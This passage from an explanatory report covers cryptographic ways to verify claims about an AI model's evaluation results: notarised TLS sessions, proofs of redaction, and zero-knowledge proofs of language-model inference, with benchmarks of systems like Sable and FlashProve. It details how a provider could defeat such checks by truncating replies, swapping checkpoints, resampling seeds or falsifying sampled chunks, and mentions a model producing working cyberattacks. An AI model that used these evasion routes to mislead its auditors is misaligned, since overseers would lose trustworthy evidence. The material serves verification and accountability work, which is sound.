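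The verifier has to be online during the session. A journalist who acts as the verifier doesn't need to trust anybody, but readers could suspect the journalist and the prover of staging the session. If the people who need convincing cannot take part, a notary can act as the verifier for them. The notary signs a statement that a genuine session with a certain server took place, together with cryptographic commitments to what each side sent. Anybody can check the signature later, but only people who trust the notary have reason to accept the statement. TLSNotary suggests asking several independent notaries to witness separate sessions and accepting the result only if enough of them agree.

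Joint computation is slow. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1-kilobyte request and 2-kilobyte response took between 3.6 and 15.5 seconds on typical fibre, cable and mobile connections, largely because the user's computer must first upload about 30 megabytes. A newer "proxy mode" took 1 to 2 seconds. In this mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the server and keeps a copy. The user later proves in zero knowledge that the copy belongs to a real session.

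Proxy mode would be a poor choice for Ruth. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) points out that the server sees the verifier's network address instead of the user's. A dashboard open only to Tarn's own network would refuse the connection, and a chat service might record a strange login. This mode also assumes nobody can interfere with the network between the verifier and the server. In the original mode, the server sees an ordinary visit from Ruth's computer, but if that is a work computer, Tarn's security team may notice it exchanging 30 megabytes with an unfamiliar address.

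The technology is close to ordinary use. TLSNotary announced its first beta version on 14 November 2026 and reports that people already use the software in real applications. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops it, lists an internal security review as in progress on its roadmap. TLSNotary works with TLS version 1.2 but not 1.3, so it fails on any site that has dropped the older version. Comparable systems support at most part of version 1.3, according to IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation project. The payment service Peer, a prominent user of the approach, switched to secure hardware for speed. TLSNotary acknowledges that this reduced the wait from about thirty seconds to less than one.

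A session proof also covers only what the server displays at that moment. If Ruth's colleague deletes a message on Monday, Ruth cannot prove on Tuesday that it was there. If Tarn runs the server, its administrators can put anything on the page. Pages from a chat service run by another company are somewhat better evidence, although Tarn's administrators may still control the names on the accounts.

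### Redacted documents

Ruth may want to publish the log itself with the working attacks and her colleagues' names blacked out. Readers would then have to trust that she changed nothing else. A Merkle tree of the log's lines would remove the need for that trust, but it doesn't work for a scanned report or for a file that someone else has already signed as a whole.

Starling's *Document Redaction* describes a tool for redacting PDFs. Starling, a lab that works on authenticating digital records, developed it in 2022 with Stanford's Applied Cryptography Group. The lab had used United Nations payroll records in an investigation of war crimes in Bosnia. The records contained personal details of people who had nothing to do with the case, but any visible editing would have given deniers an excuse to call the documents forged. The tool produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published PDF differs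 from the original only by black boxes over certain pixels, without revealing what is under the boxes. It remains a research prototype, and Starling's description gives no proving times.

Such a proof connects the published file to an original, so it is only as good as the evidence that the original is genuine. If an archive signed the scan on receiving it, the reader can trace the redacted version back to the archive. Nobody signed Ruth's log, so even if she proved that she had only added black boxes, she might have invented the file underneath. Her evidence would be stronger if the log were attached to an email that Tarn's server had signed, because the DKIM signature covers attachments. In principle, one proof could then cover both the signature and the redaction, though it would have to process a much longer email than those in the published tests.

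A redaction can mislead even if it leaves the visible text unaltered. Suppose the log has "B solved 61 of 200 tasks" on its first page and "Scoring error found; corrected result 19" on its last. Ruth could redact the last page and the proof would still be valid. An email proof can be even more misleading, since it may reveal a single sentence and hide the reply quoted beneath it. Readers can partly protect themselves by deciding in advance what the source must leave visible, such as the headings, the dates and every line that contains a total. Ruth could also show the full document to a journalist, who would confirm that the hidden parts did not change its meaning, but this would bring back some of the need for trust and some of the legal risk that she had hoped to avoid.

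### Genuine documents with wrong figures

These tools authenticate a statement about a model but don't show that it is correct. According to EthSystems' *zk-TLS*, if a site serves false data during a web session, the resulting transcript is "technically valid but semantically wrong". Tarn's mail server likewise signs an email whether or not its figures are right, and a ring signature is valid even if the signer is lying or has misread the log.

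The 61 in Ruth's log could be wrong even if everyone acted in good faith. The scoring program might have counted crashes as successes, a tester might have given B hints, or someone might have entered another checkpoint's results under B's name. If Ruth proves that the log came from Tarn and that she didn't change it, she shows only that Tarn recorded 61. Somebody has to run B to establish that it solves 61 of the 200 tasks.

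## How a zero-knowledge proof of model inference works

Tarn holds model B's weights, so it can prove what B answered without showing the weights to anyone. The simplest such proof covers one run on one input, such as the run in which B answered task 17 with an attack.

### The statement

The prover wants to establish that

there exist weights W such that Commit(W) = c and F(W, x) = y

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer and c is a commitment to the weights, W. F is the model's code, the fixed series of calculations that turns weights and a prompt into an answer. The verifier knows F, c, x and y, but not W.

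Proving only that fitting weights exist gives a weak guarantee. A hash is far shorter than a model, so a vast number of different files share each hash, even though nobody can find two of them. Some set of weights that fits both c and a false answer may well exist. Useful proofs therefore establish that the prover *knows* weights that fit. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, makes the same point about passwords: some password almost always matches a given hash, so a useful proof must show that Alice knows one. Since nobody can find a second file that fits c, a prover who knows fitting weights must know the ones used to compute c.

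Real statements contain more detail. Those in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving that an answer came from an openly published language model, include the rules for choosing each word and for stopping. Without a stopping rule, the beginning of a valid answer would also count as valid, and Tarn could cut off B's reply just before the attack.

The prover rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, records every value the model computes, and commits to the record. The verifier then asks random questions that a false record would almost always fail.

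### An exact integer model

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. This makes the result depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

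A graphics chip adds up thousands of products at a time, in an order that depends on its software and on how many other requests it is handling. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference can be enough to change a token (a word or part of a word) in the model's answer. Solberg points out that one changed token can change the rest of the answer, since each token depends on the ones before it. F(W, x) then has no single value, so nobody can prove that y equals it.

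The usual solution is an integer model, a version of the network rewritten in exact whole-number arithmetic. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, represent a real number v by a whole number q with the formula

v = S(q − z)

where S is a scale and z is the whole number that stands for zero. If S is 0.01 and z is 0, then 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.25 becomes 25. Their product is 925, in units of 0.0001, so the model has to divide by 100 and round to 9 before it goes on. Everybody must round in the same way, so the rounding rule becomes part of F. Solberg's F also has rules for ties between equally likely tokens, and it takes any random choices from a seed that the statement fixes.

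A proof made this way covers the integer version of the model, which is slightly less accurate than the original. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this substitution by proving answers from models that run in ordinary floating-point formats. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of computation. But Song had to calibrate the checks on real hardware, which suggests that they accept results within a tolerance. Solberg argues that approximate checks of floating-point computation establish something different from what exact proofs establish.

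### Recording and committing to every value

The prover runs the integer model and records every intermediate number in a trace. The verifier can then check many small steps instead of one enormous calculation. The trace also helps with operations that are hard to do with only addition and multiplication, such as division and square roots. Qu and colleagues have the prover supply the result of each of these operations as "advice", which the verifier only has to check. For example, the verifier can check that 7 is the square root of 49 by multiplying 7 by itself.

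The prover can handle a long answer in one run of the model instead of a separate run for each token. It already knows y, so it can feed the prompt and the finished answer through the model together and show at each position that the next token is the one the model would have chosen. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies the finished sequence rather than the process of generating it.

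The prover then commits to the trace. It needs to commit to the weights only once per model and can reuse that commitment, c, in many proofs. Both commitments must come before the verifier's first random question, because otherwise the prover could invent values to suit the question.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of weights, called matrices, by lists of numbers. Suppose that a model has a single step, y = Wx, where W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and x = (4, 5). Then

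y = (2·4 + 1·5, 0·4 + 3·5) = (13, 15)

To check this answer, the verifier picks two random multipliers, say r = (1, 7), and uses them to combine the two entries of y:

r·y = 1·13 + 7·15 = 118

The verifier can also combine the rows of W first, which gives rW = (1·2 + 7·0, 1·1 + 7·3) = (2, 22), and then multiply by x:

(rW)·x = 2·4 + 22·5 = 118

The two results have to agree if y is right. If the prover claims that y is (13, 16), the first calculation gives 125 and the verifier rejects the answer.

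An unlucky r can let a false answer through. For example, (20, 14) also gives 1·20 + 7·14 = 118. To limit this risk, the two parties do all their arithmetic in a field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results of p or more wrap around, so p becomes 0. If p is 10,007, the numbers in this example are too small to wrap. Suppose the verifier picks each entry of r at random from the field and the second entry of the claimed y is wrong. For any first entry of r, exactly one second entry of r makes the errors cancel. The chance that the verifier accepts the false answer is therefore 1/p, or about one in ten thousand when p is 10,007.

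For a single list x, this check takes about as much work as the multiplication itself, but it saves work when a model processes many tokens at once. Multiplying a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix by the lists for 4,096 tokens takes about 107 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 68 million. Freivalds published the method in 1977.

### Sumcheck: the same check without the weights

The verifier in the example used W to compute rW, but B's weights are secret. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented in the early 1990s, avoids this problem. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a long sum, and at the end the verifier needs only one value of one formula.

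The calculation of (rW)·x is a sum with one term for each weight:

1·2·4 + 1·1·5 + 7·0·4 + 7·3·5 = 8 + 5 + 0 + 105 = 118

In each term, the first factor comes from r, the second from W and the third from x. The protocol needs formulas for these factors. Number the rows and columns from 0, and write a for the row and b for the column. The multipliers become 1 + 6a, which is 1 in row 0 and 7 in row 1. The input becomes 4 + b. The weights become

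W(a, b) = 2 − 2a − b + 4ab

which gives 2, 1, 0 and 3 for the four combinations of row and column. This formula is the multilinear extension of the matrix, the only one that gives the right weights and never squares a variable. It also has values at places where the matrix has no weights, such as row 3 and column 2, and the protocol uses those values to catch lies.

The prover claims that the sum of (1 + 6a)·W(a, b)·(4 + b) over both rows and both columns is 118.

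1. The prover adds up the rows but leaves the column b open, and sends the resulting formula, 8 + 82b + 20b². The verifier puts in b = 0 and b = 1, gets 8 and 110, and checks that they add up to 118.
2. The verifier picks a random b, say 2. The formula gives 252 there, so the prover now has to show that the two rows add up to 252 when b is 2.
3. The prover sends a formula for the rows with b fixed at 2, which is 36a + 216a². The verifier puts in a = 0 and a = 1, gets 0 and 252, and checks that they add up to 252.
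4. The verifier picks a random a, say 3, and the formula gives 2,052.
5. The verifier works out the same value independently. The multiplier is 1 + 6·3 = 19 and the input is 4 + 2 = 6. The prover supplies W(3, 2) = 18 and proves that this value follows from the committed weights. Since 19·18·6 = 2,052, the verifier accepts.

Suppose Tarn claims the false answer (13, 16), so it has to prove a total of 125. The true first formula adds up to 118, so Tarn has to send a false one, such as 8 + 89b + 20b². At b = 2 this gives 266 instead of 252. Tarn then needs another false formula in the next round, such as 50a + 216a², which gives 2,094 at a = 3. The committed weights give 2,052, so the verifier rejects the proof.

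The verifier can accept a false total only if, in some round, the prover's false formula and the true one agree at the verifier's random point. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so the chance of this is at most 2/p in each round. In general, a sum over v variables takes v rounds, and if no variable has a power above d, the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is at most vd/p. In this example, that limit is 4 in 10,007.

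The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million weights but needs only 20 rounds, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. Thaler's version for matrix products chooses r so that the ten rounds for the rows are unnecessary. Thaler also stresses that the verifier needs only a limit on the formula's exponents and its value at one random point, not the formula itself.

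With an ordinary hash, the prover would have to reveal all four weights to show that W(3, 2) is 18. Provers instead use a polynomial commitment, which lets them prove the value of a committed formula at any one point. Solberg's version uses an error-correcting code to double the length of each list of weights, so that lists differing in even one weight produce codes differing in more than half their entries. The prover puts the code in a Merkle tree, then repeatedly combines neighbouring entries until they have shrunk to the value the verifier asked for. The verifier opens 153 random places to check that the prover combined the entries correctly.

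A real model has dozens of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The verifier doesn't know these intermediate inputs either. In Solberg's system, the sumcheck for the last layer therefore ends with two claims, one about the weights and one about the layer's input. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment and the claim about the input through a sumcheck for the previous layer. The two parties work backwards until they reach the prompt, which the verifier knows. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the values that pass between layers, so several computers can work on the proofs at the same time.

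### Lookup tables for the other steps

Between matrix multiplications, a model rounds numbers, computes exponentials and square roots, and applies other nonlinear functions. Building these steps from additions and multiplications is possible but inefficient. According to Qu and colleagues, earlier systems needed hundreds or even thousands of relations for a single operation.

A lookup table is simpler. F includes a public list of every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair in the trace is on the list. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries for each function. Solberg puts everything into one table of about 67 million rows.

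Tables can also show that a number lies within a certain range, which rounding requires. To divide 118 by 16, the prover supplies the quotient 7 and the remainder 6. The verifier checks that 16·7 + 6 = 118 and looks up the remainder in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. Without the table, the prover could claim a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 70.

The prover handles the choice of the next token in a similar way. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, which contains 152,064 tokens for the Qwen2.5 model in Solberg's tests. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prover subtracts every other score from the highest and uses range checks to show that no difference is negative.

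A proof for a large model can contain hundreds of billions of lookups. A method called LogUp checks them together by turning each value into a fraction. Suppose the trace contains the remainders 6, 6 and 13. The prover reports how often it used each table entry, and the verifier picks a random number Z. If the report is right, then

1/(Z − 6) + 1/(Z − 6) + 1/(Z − 13) = 2/(Z − 6) + 1/(Z − 13)

The left side comes from the trace and the right side from the table. If the prover puts a remainder of 70 in the trace, the left side also contains 1/(Z − 70). The table has no entry for 70, so nothing the prover reports can make the two sides equal, except at a few values of Z. Another sumcheck-based protocol adds the fractions. If the table lists inputs and outputs, the verifier first combines each pair into one number, input + β·output, using a random β.

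### Keeping values from wrapping around

Because arithmetic in a field wraps around, an equation can hold there but be false for ordinary numbers. In the earlier division of 118 by 16, with p = 10,007, a dishonest prover could claim a quotient of 632 and a remainder of 13. The remainder is in the permitted range, and 16·632 + 13 = 10,125, which wraps around to 118. Both checks pass, although the claimed quotient is about 90 times the correct one.

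Limiting the quotient too fixes this. If another table restricts it to the numbers from 0 to 511, then 16 times the quotient plus the remainder is at most 8,191. That is below 10,007, so the equation can hold in the field only if it also holds in ordinary arithmetic.

Designers can also choose a field so large that nothing in the model comes near p. Qu and colleagues do this, but larger numbers make the arithmetic slower. Solberg's p is about 2.1 billion, small enough for fast arithmetic on ordinary chips, and a single sum inside the model can reach a quarter of that. Solberg therefore gives every equation explicit limits and proves that no equation can wrap. During development, a randomised search found forged values that would have satisfied one equation, and Solberg added a limit to exclude them.

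Wrapping also affects LogUp. If a prover uses the forbidden value 70 exactly p times, the fractions add up to p/(Z − 70), which is 0 in the field, so the forgery doesn't change the total. Solberg's largest proofs contain about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so this is possible in practice. Solberg prevents it by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than p and checking each batch against its own counts.

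### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

The trick of taking the random questions from hashes, so that a newspaper's readers can check the proof later, is called the Fiat–Shamir method.

In the example, Tarn would hash c, x, y and its commitment to the trace, and use the result as r. It would then write down the first sumcheck formula, hash everything again to get b, write down the second formula, and hash once more to get a. A reader repeats the hashes and makes the same checks as the live verifier.

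The order matters because a prover who knows a question in advance can cheat. If Tarn knew that r would be (1, 7), it could claim the false answer (20, 14). If it knew that b would be 2, it could defend the false total of 125 with the formula 8 + 96b + 13b². This gives 8 and 117 at b = 0 and b = 1, which add up to 125, but it also gives the true value of 252 at b = 2, so Tarn could answer honestly from then on. With Fiat–Shamir, y goes into the hash that produces r, and the first formula goes into the hash that produces b. If Tarn changes either one to suit a question, it gets a different question. (The hash has to cover the whole public statement, and designers who left part of it out have produced systems that accept forged proofs.)

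Fiat–Shamir also gives a cheat unlimited private attempts, which a live verifier would not. Tarn could try one false answer after another until the hash gave a convenient r. With p = 10,007 this would take about ten thousand attempts, or a fraction of a second on a laptop. Thaler reports that nearly 2<sup>64</sup> hashes cost about $45,000 in 2020, and that the usual advice is to make a forgery take at least 2<sup>100</sup> steps. A field of 2.1 billion numbers is much too small to meet that standard, so Solberg draws most of the random questions from a larger field of about 2<sup>124</sup> elements built on it. With an added puzzle that makes each attempt take more computation, Solberg calculates an error of 2<sup>−103</sup>.

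### Making the proof zero-knowledge

The proof described so far would leak the weights. In the first round of the example, the prover sent the formula 8 + 82b + 20b². The verifier knows that 4 + b is a factor, because it comes from x. The verifier can divide by it to get 2 + 20b, which is 2 in column 0 and 22 in column 1, and so learn that rW is (2, 22). A second proof with r = (1, 3) would reveal (2, 10), and the two results determine all four weights.

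Sumcheck is not zero-knowledge by itself, so designers have to combine it with suitable commitments (ZKProof 2020), which Solberg has not yet done. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals the encoded weights at 153 places, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct every weight. This does no harm if the model is already public, but a company that used the system for a secret model would gradually reveal its weights.

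A zero-knowledge version has to hide both what the prover opens and what it sends in each round. The prover protects the openings by mixing random numbers into the committed data, much as a salt protects a short message.

The prover can keep the sumcheck rounds from revealing secret values in several ways. Jolt, a general-purpose proof system, hides the formulas in Pedersen commitments. The verifier can add these commitments together without opening them, and so can check that the hidden values at 0 and 1 add up to the hidden total from the previous round. The prover can also commit to a random formula in advance and run sumcheck on the real formula plus a random multiple of the committed one, so that every message looks random. Song masks the values that depend on the weights, but acknowledges that the formal argument for zero knowledge is still incomplete for one version of the system.

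Another approach is to leave the original proof unchanged but unpublished, and make a second, zero-knowledge proof that the prover has a first proof which passes every check. Solberg plans to do this and has built some of the components. VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to a family of existing proof systems. According to Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, it adds only about 3% to the prover's work.

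Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the model's output y, which is part of the statement being proved. If y is a working attack, anyone who reads the statement can use it, so Tarn might have to show the statement only to a regulator.

### What the statement leaves out

The statement doesn't connect c to Tarn. Someone with a grudge could train an openly published model to answer task 17 with a working attack, commit to the new weights, and truthfully prove that the committed model produced the attack. If a model's weights are public, anyone can check c by recomputing it from them. For a secret model like B, something else must connect c to Tarn, such as Tarn's signature on c or an inspector who watched Tarn compute it.

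The verifier also needs to know that F is the right function. Solberg assumes that a public registry lists c together with a hash of the model's tables and other constants. The verifier needs a source for these other than the company, which could otherwise change what the model computes by changing the tables.

Tarn could also commit to checkpoint A and produce valid proofs of A's answers while its customers use B. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously and then demand a proof of the answer they received. Tarn could not prove an answer from B using a commitment to A, unless A would have given the same answer. The service must run the same integer model that the proof describes for this to work. If customers get a floating-point version, even an honest company will sometimes be unable to prove the answer it gave.

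The statement also doesn't establish whether x was a fair question. Almost any model would produce a working attack if the prompt contained a complete one and asked the model to repeat it. Readers can judge whether the prompt was fair only if they see all of it, including any instructions that the company places before the user's words, but Wang's system can keep the prompt secret and publish only a commitment to it.

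Tarn might want B to look harmless. Many models choose their words partly at random, so Tarn could run task 17 a hundred times and prove only the one answer in which B failed. Solberg prevents this by computing the random seed partly from a number that the verifier picks. Tarn could still decline to answer whenever it disliked the seed, so the verifier has to count the refusals.

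## What proofs of language model inference cost and cover in 2026

Proving a short answer from a mid-sized language model now costs a few cents. An early proof of a single word from a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 90 hours. In 2024, the zkLLM system proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) on one GPU.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a cryptographic proof of a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. That is nearly 1,000 seconds per token, as if the prover had to start again for each one. Newer systems avoid restarting by running the prompt and the finished reply through the model together.

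Solberg compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a 32-billion-parameter model, 40 to 64 times less. Part of the gain comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. Unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the weights, but this probably saves little time. Anthropic's FlashProve hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds, though on shorter texts.

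### The systems compared

Anthropic presented FlashProve on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic wants to let users check that an answer came from the model the developer names, rather than from an attacker or a model that a routing service substituted to save money. The figures for FlashProve below come from the Sable paper, where Solberg compares the two systems.

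Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reached a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only some parts of a run. The table calls their system SLP, for Sampled Layerwise Proofs. The DeepProve figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and those for FlashProve-Next, which is unrelated to Anthropic's system despite its name, from Song. (One MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.)

| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | What the run proved | Proving time | Proof size and checking time | Weights hidden? |
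|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million; Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU servers | Whole generated sequences | At best 174 tokens a minute (GPT-2) or 86 (Gemma 3) | Checked in 1 to 3.7 s | Described as zero-knowledge |
| SLP | Llama 2, 70 billion | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 5 of the 163 parts of a run | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB, checked in 46.3 s | No |
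| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | A prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens in total | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB, checked in 18.8 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | One H100 GPU | The next token after each of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | About 18.8 MB per text | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One RTX 6000D GPU | 153 samples from one reply | 450 s | 8 MiB, checked in 10.8 s | Yes, but the formal argument is unfinished |

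Llama 4 Maverick is less of an outlier than its size suggests because it is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 16 billion of 400.7 billion. FlashProve still has to commit to all the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, but only once per commitment.

The company Attestable reports a faster result, 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. The claim is plausible, since Sable reaches about 44 tokens per second on a model of nearly the same size. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable's announcement doesn't name the proof system or give the parameters behind its stated security level. Outsiders therefore cannot check how strong the proofs are.

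### One token or a whole reply

Sable's proofs cover the most. One proof establishes every token of the reply, where the reply stopped and any random choices made in picking the tokens. The test sequences had long prompts and only 16 generated tokens, but Solberg found that the resources a proof needs depend on the total length and hardly at all on how much of it the model wrote. The proof for the longest test sequence, which had 16,384 tokens, took 398 seconds to make and 40 seconds to check, and its size was 346 MiB.

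A FlashProve proof normally checks a single token, the one the model rates most likely after a given text. Checking a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs. In batches of 24, each proof takes about nine seconds of GPU time, so the whole reply would take about 77 minutes. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply at once, but it applies a looser test than whether the model rated each token most likely.

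According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as complete, so Tarn could leave out the attack in B's answer to task 17 by cutting the answer short.

Lim and Yong leave most of the computation unproved. They divide the run of the 70-billion-parameter model into 163 consecutive chunks, roughly two for each layer. The prover first commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and the verifier then chooses which chunks the prover must prove. The prover must always prove the first and last chunks, because they tie the run to the prompt and the answer. In the large test, the prover proved these two and three others chosen at random.

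Checking a sample of chunks would work well against a company that secretly ran another model. If Tarn committed to checkpoint B but ran checkpoint A, and training had changed every layer, every chunk would be false and any sample would expose the switch.

Checking a random sample of chunks works badly against a company that wants to falsify one answer. Tarn could run B honestly most of the way, replace the values at one boundary, and continue honestly to a harmless reply. Lim and Yong do not claim that every false answer can be produced with so few changes, but where one can, only two chunks are false and the random sample misses both about 96% of the time. If Tarn needed only one false chunk, an auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same falsified run for an even chance of catching it, and 160 for a 95% chance.

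The random choice of chunks also has to come from a source the prover can't influence. If the prover derived it from a hash of its own commitments, it could keep changing the run until the sample missed the false chunks. On the small model GPT-2, Lim and Yong found that each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a cheating prover could make 80 a second. A sampled proof of this kind can therefore convince a newspaper's readers only if they know that Tarn fixed its commitments before such a source produced the random numbers.

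Song also uses sampling, but one version takes 315 samples, enough to keep the chance of a successful forgery below one in a trillion even if the cheat makes 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. (The version in the table takes 153 and relies on an outside source of randomness.) The guarantee only limits how much of the work can be false. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every reply and still pass. That may be enough for a customer who suspects that a company is serving a cheaper model, but not for a reader who wants to know whether B wrote ten particular lines of attack code. Lowering both limits to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof 6.6 times as much work, and the ten lines could still be among the false tenth.

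### The cost of 1,000 proofs

An evaluation involves many runs of a model, so the cost of proofs in bulk matters more than the cost of one. Solberg's GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. Proving 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, one at a time, would take

1,000 × 92.5 s = 92,500 s ≈ 25.7 GPU-hours

which costs about $64. The proofs would fill about 132 GiB, and one processor core would need a little over five hours to check them. Putting four sequences in each proof lets them share the work on the weights. The same job then takes 17.6 GPU-hours and costs $44, and the proofs are less than half the size. These figures leave out the commitment to the weights, which the company makes once per model, and about 24 minutes of preparing the software on a new machine.

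Running the model on those 1,000 sequences without proofs would take about half an hour and cost $1.29. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run it proves, or about 90 times as long as an ordinary, well-optimised serving system would take. FlashProve's overhead is similar. Song puts it at 71 to 93 times the work of reading the same text on an ordinary system, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times.

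No company is likely to buy dozens of times more hardware to prove every reply. Song proposes that the company commit to all replies and prove a random 1% of them. If proving a reply takes about 100 times as much computing as generating it, this would roughly double the service's computing. A company that cheated on a large share of its traffic would probably be caught, but a single falsified reply would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

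A whistleblower's claim usually concerns a few answers, so the cost of proving them is hardly an obstacle. If B were about the size of Qwen2.5-32B and each of Tarn's 200 tasks fitted into 4,096 tokens, Tarn could prove all the answers for about $13. But Tarn's engineers would first have to build an integer version of B and a prover for it, which takes far more effort than running the proofs. Ruth has no way to make them do this.

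### How much accuracy the integer model loses

All the larger systems in the table except FlashProve-Next prove claims about an integer version of the model, which can give different answers from the original. Researchers usually measure the difference by giving both versions the same text and counting how often they rate the same next token as most likely.

Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original at 86.3% of positions. Versions compressed to 8 bits by two common methods agree with it at 94% and 95.5%. Lim and Yong's integer models agree at about 85% of positions with a more precise version running in the same software. FlashProve's integer model chooses the same token as the original at 93.2% of positions in one set of texts and 90.6% in another.

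These differences add up over a reply. If the two versions disagreed independently at 13.7% of positions, they would produce the same 20 tokens only about one time in twenty. An integer version of B would therefore almost never reproduce the exact attack Ruth saw in the log.

The integer version might still solve the same tasks, since its answers often differ from the original's only in wording. Solberg's integer model scored 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6% for the original, and 81.8% rather than 83.2% on a broad test of knowledge. Another model, Qwen3-32B, lost more in mathematics, falling from 93.9% to 92.2%. Much of that drop came from a change in style. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and it made more mistakes in those answers.

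The performance loss on hacking tasks is harder to predict, because they need long chains of correct decisions and neither Solberg nor Lim and Yong tested anything like them. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. If B solves 61 tasks, a loss of one or two percentage points would leave it well above Tarn's limit of 40, but nobody has shown that the loss would be that small.

A valid proof doesn't reveal a bad conversion to integers either, because it only shows what the integer model did. In Lim and Yong's experiments, an early integer version of a small model produced nonsense because the conversion had rounded the values passing between layers to 12 bits. A proof of that output would still have been valid. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the problem.

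More precision makes proving slower. Solberg found that using 12-bit instead of 8-bit numbers in one part of the attention calculation, in which the model compares tokens with one another, would close about a third of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B. The estimated proving time would rise by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384.

Customers would have to get the integer version too, and Solberg built software to serve it. The software generates text about as fast as a standard 8-bit system when handling one request, and at 79% of that system's speed when handling 32 at once. It is considerably slower at reading long prompts. A company would give up some speed and accuracy on all its traffic to prove a few answers.

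### How proofs can leak the weights

Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 Sable proofs would give away a secret model's weights comes from a short calculation.

The prover stores the weights in columns of up to about 8.4 million, which the error-correcting code doubles to about 16.8 million code values. Any half of these are enough to recover the column. The prover arranges the code values in 2<sup>22</sup> groups of four (about 4.2 million groups), and every proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. After T proofs, a collector can expect to have seen this fraction of the groups:

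1 − e<sup>−153T/2<sup>22</sup></sup>

The fraction reaches one half when T is about 19,000. A popular service that attached a proof to each reply would soon pass that number, and customers could pool their proofs. Two hundred proofs, one for each of Tarn's tasks, would reveal only about 0.7% of the groups. Tarn might accept that risk if only a regulator received the proofs, though the regulator would have to keep them secure and Tarn would have to count them.

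Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the leak, but FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. One GPU would take almost five years to produce that many, but a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. The company would then have to commit to the weights again, and outsiders would need some assurance that the new commitment was to the same model. Song designed a commitment without this limit, but has used it for full-strength proofs of complete replies only with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A trial proof for a 4-billion-parameter model checked only a handful of samples.

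Song notes that FlashProve also requires the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, to be public. Many companies treat these details as trade secrets.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Proving takes so much work because the proof accounts for every step. Several cheaper methods check a few values from the run instead.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to every value the model computes, then open only those along a path through the network. The client checks that the opened values are consistent with each other. Committing to the whole run takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the proof is about 1.7 megabytes. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, about 67,000 times as long, but its proof was only 183 kilobytes.

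This method is fast because it gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that different models produce values different enough for a spot check to tell them apart. That is reasonable if a provider swaps the whole model, but the method gives less protection if someone changes a few values to alter one answer, because the path may miss them. The openings also show the client some of the numbers inside the model, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret would have to limit how many it gives out.

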